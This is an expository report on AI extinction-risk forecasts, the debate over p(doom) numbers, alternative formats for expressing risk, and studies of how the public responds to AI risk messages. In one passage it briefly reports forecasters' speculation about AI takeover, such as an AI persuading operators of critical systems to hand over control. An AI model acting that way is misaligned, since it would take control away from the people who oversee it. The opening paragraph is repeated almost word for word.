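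The largest body of evidence comes from forecasts of AI progress, which has often been faster than forecasters predicted. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast for December was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

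In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for December. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

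But forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group's forecasts for 2025, which covered developments that might come before AI speeds up its own research. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The errors may be smaller when forecasters look only a year ahead.

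### Do the misses on AI progress mean that the risk is higher?

They give anyone who expected slow progress and thinks fast progress is more dangerous a reason to raise their estimate. The superforecasters of 2022 fit this description well. They made their final forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction when told to assume very advanced AI by 2070. The panel's experts also think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress does.

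Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will advance. In 2026 their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They made the 0.38% forecast in 2022, when they held a different view of AI, so it may not reflect what they think today.

The superforecasters' own answers suggest a rough limit on how much higher the figure should be. If they had been certain in 2022 that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 would have been about 1%, well below the 6% that the AI experts gave on the same assumption. The limit is only rough because the assumption covers any arrival date up to 2070, and AI that arrives in 2030 leaves much less time to prepare than AI that arrives in 2069.

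Faster AI progress could also improve some defenses. Several teams in the tournament argued that AI might strengthen security and help with safety research. A forecaster who was surprised by how good AI became at mathematics should probably expect more from it in those areas too.

The experts as a group were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters and also gave higher risks, but individuals who forecast more accurately did not give consistently higher or lower risks. The misses therefore do not show that the people who worry most are the best forecasters. This could change as more questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters predicted AI would score at least 60% on a very hard coding test by 2030, well above the median forecast. The institute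 wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what else they believe. That should help settle how fast AI is moving, but a coding score is weak evidence about whether a very capable AI would try to kill anyone, or whether people could stop it.

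## Objections to single AI risk probabilities, and the proposed alternatives

Suppose two experts both give a p(doom) of 20%. One thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century, and an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The other is certain AGI is coming and thinks there is a 20% chance that it would kill everyone. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, the first expert's p(doom) would rise to 80% and the second's would stay at 20%.

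A third expert might say 20% only because she expects governments to restrict AI, and would say 50% if she thought they would do nothing. A minister who takes her 20% as the risk of doing nothing will think she is much less worried about inaction than she is. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would not be a reason to cancel the mission.

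A p(doom) figure may not refer to a single event. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has seen people give a p(doom) of about 45% when they put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance of an AI takeover at 50%. A casual listener would probably think they meant a 45% chance of extinction.

An expert can fix all this by stating the event, the deadline and the conditions. But some critics would still object to her number.

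### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, wrote the essay that drew the asteroid comment. They object to governments using these probabilities, though they accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise and agree that people can give probabilities for unique events. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who wants to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to explain the decision to the people who lose by it, and citing a forecaster's 10% estimate does not explain it.

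Most risk estimates come from a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. The choice is harder in politics, where a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

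A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No recorded asteroid impact has ended civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI has no such theory. People have tried to estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether anyone could control AGI.

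The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations forecasters wrote in the 2022 extinction tournament and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet so that computers run faster. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

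Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust her estimate of AI risk, because people can't tell from it whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the honest forecaster had the better Brier score.

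The figure of a trillion depends on the two people forecasting different events, so that their luck is independent. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would have a chance below 1%. That is far fewer, but the Good Judgment Project had just 380 questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice.

They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles giving a high p(doom) is a way to show commitment. But Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could also bias AI researchers toward low estimates, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone may well refuse to build it.

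Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Their best example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was *only* 15%. They want governments to choose policies that make sense for a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

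### Replies in defense of numbers

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and say the same of the Andromeda galaxy. To separate the two, she needs a stronger phrase for Andromeda, then another for something in between, and she ends up with a worse version of the percentage scale. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use numbers to make this kind of distinction. To show how strange they found Khan's remark, they wrote that 15% was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.015%.

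Alexander is right about communication, but his evidence that the numbers are reliable comes from forecasts of events like a president's impeachment. Cosmos Institute proposes asking whether real-world evidence can correct an estimate. If an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that COVID killed 10% of the people it infected, hospital data would soon have shown that the figure was too high, but no comparable data would correct a p(doom) of 30%.

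Another reply is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching but had no large statistical trials to support them, so NASA had to decide using rough and disputed judgments. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say what figure they are starting from. He would rather they state those beliefs, even if the beliefs turn out to be wrong.

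This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks governments can leave the probability out. It's weaker against the argument about legitimacy, since a minister who admits to relying on a guess still has to justify making other people bear the consequences. But leaving AI unrestricted also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Another commenter asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The question seems fair, since their claim needs some support too.

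Defenders also say numbers help people find the facts they disagree about and early signs that could change their minds. If a skeptic says a big AI-assisted cyberattack would raise her estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, everyone learns what to watch for. The evidence for this is modest. In the eight-week study that began with one group estimating 0.1% and another 25%, participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best questions was expected to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2.

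### Critics who think the risk is high

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, and Cosmos Institute lists his p(doom) as roughly 95–100%, but he wishes people would stop asking for the number. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he complains that the number isn't conditional on what people do, that people who give the same number can have very different ideas of how AI works, and that most of them have no training in calibration. He also thinks p(doom) has become a badge of identity, like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying questions.

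Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people make these judgments in rough log-odds, a scale on which every tenfold change in the odds is an equal step. Odds of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 are one step apart, but as percentages they are 91% and 99%. Someone who can judge the danger only to within about one step can't honestly choose between the two. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) for a similar reason. He wasn't confident in his answer, and he thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

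Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. We would learn more about how someone thinks AI works from that answer than from "40%". Commenters on the post objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means or how low the risk must be for extinction to count as prevented, and that several measures might work together when none is sufficient alone. One commenter compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

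Another commenter thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. Two people can both say that they "take the risk seriously" when one means 0.5% and the other 50%, and giving numbers exposes that hundredfold disagreement. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, which explained much of why they wanted different laws. They probably couldn't have shown this difference as quickly in words. Yudkowsky's objections are better reasons to ask a follow-up question than to avoid asking for a number.

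### Belief and plausibility

The probability that someone assigns from ignorance depends on how she lists the possibilities. Alexander writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But if she listed three possibilities (extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither) and was equally ignorant about each, she would give extinction a probability of one third. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests a way to report the ignorance itself.

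If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have stars, so the *plausibility* of rolling one is 4/6. Belief is the strength of the evidence for something, and plausibility is what remains after you subtract the strength of the evidence against it from 1. The gap between them, 3/6 here, is your ignorance. If you turned over a hidden side and found it blank, your belief would stay at 1/6 and the plausibility would fall to 3/6.

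Lohn puts the *probability* of a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. This assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden side has a 50% chance of having a star would say 5/12, or about 42%.

For AI, Lohn writes an expert's judgment as three numbers that add up to one: the certainty that there will be a catastrophe ($C$), the certainty that there won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Then

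$$\text{belief} = C \qquad \text{plausibility} = C + I \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Experts can have very different probabilities of a catastrophe even if they see equally little evidence that one will happen. If their views are written as triplets of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, a skeptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has one of 25%. The probabilities differ because the skeptic thinks there is good evidence that a catastrophe won't happen. These triplets are hypothetical, since nobody asked the real experts for theirs.

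The probability formula gives misleading results when ignorance is high. An expert with [0.01, 0, 0.99] has hardly any evidence of danger and none of safety, yet the formula gives her a probability of 100%.

Lohn's main calculation combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts, who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the triplets of belief, disbelief and ignorance are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. Neither expert then has evidence against a catastrophe, so the plausibility is 100%. The combined belief is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.80$, or 32%.

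If each expert's remaining weight goes to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The analyst multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of $0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$, and on no catastrophe with $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of $0.03 / 0.71$, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

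If the analyst thinks the experts are only 30% reliable, she multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
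| The experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The experts are 30% reliable and share the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The views of the same two experts can be combined into a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on choices a minister would never see. Lohn admits this is an important shortcoming. Logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging, is probably the best choice for AI because most of the experts have read the same papers.

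The 4.2% is especially odd because it is lower than either expert's estimate. Dempster's rule treats each expert as a separate source of evidence against catastrophe, which is reasonable if people would otherwise have put the probability at 50%. But if both experts had started at 1%, and independent discoveries had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating probabilities) would give a combined figure of 81%.

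The theory is well established outside the AI debate. Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the theory's language as a generalization of the ordinary Bayesian one and traces similar arguments to the seventeenth century. At Sandia, an American government laboratory, Darby (2006) applied the theory to terrorist attacks in *Evaluation of Risk from Acts of Terrorism*.

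Lohn's proposal is demanding for readers, who have to remember that a plausibility of 75% doesn't mean a 75% chance. Lohn sees it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but "confidence" is an everyday word too, and people often confuse it with probability. Lohn doesn't report testing the proposal on readers. Lohn also expects that large plausibility numbers might push governments toward more aggressive action. The simplest part of the proposal may be the most useful. Officials would keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

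### Ranges

A range is easier to understand. The LessWrong post suggests that most people should give their p(doom) as "somewhere between X and Y", because few have a more precise calibrated belief.

The expert still has to explain what her range covers. "1% to 50%" could be the spread of opinion among her colleagues, or the range of estimates she might hold after another year of research. Readers may also pick a different middle than she would. The midpoint is about 25%, but someone who thinks in multiples would choose about 7%, which is seven times 1% and a seventh of 50%.

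Ranges are better tested than the other alternatives. In Mandel and Irwin's study, readers understood a range about as well on its own as with a probability word beside it. But the lowest range they saw was 10–40%, so the result may not hold for a range like 0.1–5%.

### Forecasts conditional on a policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. The LessWrong post recommends at least distinguishing the overall risk from the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure may be much too high, and that people will quote it as a forecast of what will happen.

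Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their Harvard survey may have drawn higher estimates by asking respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also asked how confident respondents were in their estimates, and before the talk only 17% were "very" or "completely" confident. A newspaper could easily report the median estimate and leave out both the assumption and respondents' low confidence.

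The Forecasting Research Institute has published conditional forecasts that people can check fairly soon. Its median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. But these forecasts compare rates of AI progress, and a minister wants to know the effect of a policy.

The difference matters because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a treaty and 10% with one. If it isn't, the risk is 2% without a treaty and 1% with one. The treaty halves the risk either way. But governments are more likely to sign it when the danger is obvious, say with a chance of 80% if AI is very dangerous and 20% if it isn't. A forecaster who knows all this should give these answers:

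$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{treaty}) = 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 8.2\%$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no treaty}) = 0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 5.6\%$$

A minister comparing 8.2% with 5.6% would conclude that the treaty is dangerous. To avoid this, the question has to be about what the treaty would change, with everything else held the same. No experiment seems to have tested whether readers notice this problem, or even remember the condition a day later.

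### Thresholds of acceptable risk

Someone who can't estimate the risk precisely may still be able to say whether it is too high. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster economic growth that AI might bring, rather than predicting the probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive, though it leaves open which precautions to take.

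A threshold for a particular policy follows from its costs and benefits. If a precaution costs $K$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk of a loss $L$, it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{K}{rL}$$

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. A licensing law that costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk would then be worth having if the probability of extinction is above about 0.006%. A halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and removes half the risk would be worth it only if the probability is above 1.25%. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts, whose estimates range from 0.25% to 12%, would all support the law but disagree about the halt. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is also high enough to justify the law. The law is the sort of policy Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because it makes sense for a wide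 range of estimates.

Nobody has measured $r$, the share of the risk that a licensing law would remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the figure of one tenth is as much of a guess as any p(doom). A law that drove research into secrecy could even increase the risk.

The size of the loss, $L$, is also a problem. If it includes everyone who might ever be born, the threshold falls almost to zero, and almost any imagined danger would justify almost any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this doesn't matter for AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply depends on accepting a figure like 5%, so it doesn't answer someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million.

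To use a threshold, readers first have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. That is a question about values, and forecasters have no special authority to answer it. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that some heads of AI companies have given estimates of about 10–25% and kept building. They may accept a very high threshold, or think somebody else would build the technology anyway. No experiment seems to have tested whether people judge AI risk differently when they see a threshold next to an estimate.

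Cosmos Institute would rather set thresholds for observable harms and start with precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse. For example, a government could decide in advance to suspend a type of AI system if it caused a certain number of serious accidents. Officials could apply such a rule without estimating p(doom), and the public could check whether they had followed it. But the rule would only help against dangers that cause smaller accidents first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

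## How the public and policymakers respond to AI risk messages

None of the studies described here compared the formats directly by showing randomly chosen people the same AI risk as a clock, a phrase or a number, then recording what they believed and did. In November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) still called for controlled studies that vary the framing of AI risk and measure attitudes and behavior. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns warnings about terrorism, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and the studies of AI messages mostly vary the topic rather than the format.

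### Colors for terrorism

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a color scale for the threat of terrorism, with green for low, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The national level never fell below yellow. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners. From later that month until the scale ended in 2011, the country stayed at yellow and air travel at orange. Travelers who heard "orange" at the airport year after year could not tell what the danger was or what to do about it.

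A government task force reported in 2009 that the public had little confidence in the color-coded terrorism alert system. In January 2011 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced that the department would withdraw it because the colors gave people too little practical information. The department replaced the colors with written alerts that describe the threat, suggest what people can do, and expire on a stated date.

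The colors probably got stuck partly because lowering them was risky for officials. Voters would blame a secretary who moved to green a week before an attack, but not one who stayed at yellow. Raising the level also invited suspicion. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, left the level unchanged just before the 2004 presidential election. He later wrote that fellow cabinet members had argued for raising it, and that he had wondered whether their reason was security or politics.

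The people who set the Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock face less of this pressure. Their clocks also have less to do, since they only have to get people's attention, whereas the colors had to guide airports and police from day to day.

### A 44% chance of a nuclear attack

The Doomsday Clock has moved far more than the terror colors did, but there is little sign that the public's estimates moved with it. *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020) surveyed 2,050 Americans in spring 2018, a few months after the clock moved to two minutes to midnight, and another 1,479 that summer. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated their likelihood of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at an average of 43.7 in the first survey and 44.2 in the second. A review of more than 50 studies from 1945 to the mid-1980s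 found that people put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, during a period when the clock ranged from two to twelve minutes to midnight.

This doesn't prove that the clock has no effect. Lytle and Karl did not ask about the clock, and an average can stay the same while many people change their minds. The questions also differed, since a single bomb could affect someone without starting a nuclear war.

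Respondents may have been expressing uncertainty or worry rather than estimating a probability. The most common answer was exactly 50, which the slider labeled "equally likely as unlikely" and which people often choose when they have no idea. Respondents also made little allowance for time. Lytle and Karl's model predicts an answer of 50 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. If they have 60 and 10 years left to live, the younger person's answer implies a risk of about 1.1% a year and the older person's about 4%. At the younger person's rate, the risk over 10 years would be only 11%. Both age groups seem more likely to have been using the slider to show how worried they were, although perhaps people who remember the Cold War do think the danger is several times greater.

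Participants also took very little action despite their high estimates. Lytle and Karl offered them eight links to information about nuclear threats and how to prepare for them, but only 24% clicked on any in the first survey and 20% in the second. Earlier research suggests this is partly because many people imagine nuclear war as total destruction, which makes preparing seem pointless. They might well feel the same about extinction from AI.

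Pictures can help when a message recommends a useful action. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2021) reports an experiment in which Americans saw advice on preparing for a nuclear attack in different formats. Infographics worked best, and a message in any format made people more confident and better at recalling the recommended action. The experiment tested advice, so it doesn't show whether pictures are a good way to express how likely an attack is.

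### Does fear work?

Critics of the Doomsday Clock worry that constant alarm makes people give up. Researchers have argued about frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors such messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Some psychologists expect frightened people to protect themselves by ignoring the message or finding fault with it.

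The largest body of evidence mostly supports the first side. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups, totaling 27,372 people, who had seen messages about dangers such as smoking, cancer and drunk driving. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who saw the message ahead of about 61% of those who did not. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear made things worse.

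Frightening messages worked better when they also assured people that they could take the recommended action, or that the action would help. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising. A campaigner on AI could ask for a one-time action like signing a petition. But honestly promising that signing will help is harder than making the same promise about a personal precaution such as wearing a cycle helmet, because no individual can make AI safe. These results suggest that a warning without that promise would be weaker but would not backfire.

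An effect on intentions does not guarantee an effect on behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, in which frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured behavior. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening element and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

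Fear may also wear off as people get used to it. *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* (De Graaf, Bal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 154 and 368 participants, that compared climate messages conveying a high or a low threat. The high-threat messages did not make people more willing to act or to accept climate policies, nor did they increase skepticism or avoidance. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people had already heard so much about climate doom that one more message changed nothing. The smaller experiment might have missed an effect. If half the participants were in each group, it would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.29, while the larger one would have had about an 80% chance.

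### Belief, sharing and costly action

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then reported their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share on social media a fact about meat, dairy and emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from a list, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page finished.

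| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | up 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | up 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | up 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | no increase; four approaches seemed to reduce it |

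In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, arousing negative emotions increased sharing the most, but it was also one of the four approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting. If the study had measured only sharing, the frightening material would have looked like a clear success.

The drop in tree planting may be due to a lack of time. The approaches that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest, and people who set aside 15 minutes for a survey have less time left to plant trees after a longer approach. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the approaches increased planting, but arousing negative emotions did not. Belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, so it could not rise much.

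This is a reason not to judge warnings about AI by how widely people share them. Defenders of the Doomsday Clock point out that the whole world hears about each new setting, but this shows only that people share the news, not that they do anything else. Number puzzles are an odd proxy for political action, though, because someone who won't do them might still write to a senator.

### Which AI warnings people find compelling

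Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would move people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

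Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked them fourth.

The method measures only relative appeal. Respondents have to rank one message below another in every question, so one theme would come last even if all six were very persuasive. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and a badly worded message about extinction could have done the same to its theme.

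Participants chose between messages and did not have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Even the winning theme might therefore produce little political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor result for extinction. One, from terror management theory, is that reminders of death make people defensive. But when Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, their data supported none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying the theory to AI.

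Their other main explanation, which seems more plausible, is that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. One 1965 study in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection compared threats to men themselves, to their families and to the nation. The threat to the family shifted attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations and the threat to the nation by 0.01. Each group had fewer than 30 men, so the result proves little, but it fits with how well messages about children performed.

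A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit with raising public concern. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI campaigners have no comparable images or memories to draw on.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

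Some critics object to extinction warnings because such warnings might distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with opening sentences, about existential threats from AI. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

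Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, raising their ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential threats.

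This is good evidence that one person can worry about both. But the participants answered right after reading, and the critics' argument is also about news coverage and legislative time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether extinction warnings take up that coverage and time.

### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

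Attendees' mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because attendees chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move from one range's midpoint to the next. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

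| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the others had already heard the arguments. The experts' average fell, but this reflects only two people out of ten.

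The study had no comparison group. If another audience had heard a skeptic for an hour, its estimates might have fallen by as much, which would suggest that people move toward whoever they heard last. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. The two men on stage also ran the study, and did not check whether the new estimates lasted. The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. It's not obvious that an hour of argument about an event nobody has data on should make people more confident.

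Agreement also varies widely by audience. Before the talk, 93% of the survey's 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

### What the polls measure

Wording makes a large difference in polls of the wider public too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys, using only those that recruited people at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the gap varied widely.

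Some of the variation comes from whether people can choose a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) lets respondents say they are equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and 37% did. Gallup also offers a middle answer, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten Gallup respondents chose "more harm than good". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports views on AI's effect on the country over the next decade.

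| Poll | Negative | Positive | Anything else | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 52% | 9% | 39% | 5.8 |
| Gallup | nearly 40% | 9% | about half | more than 4 |
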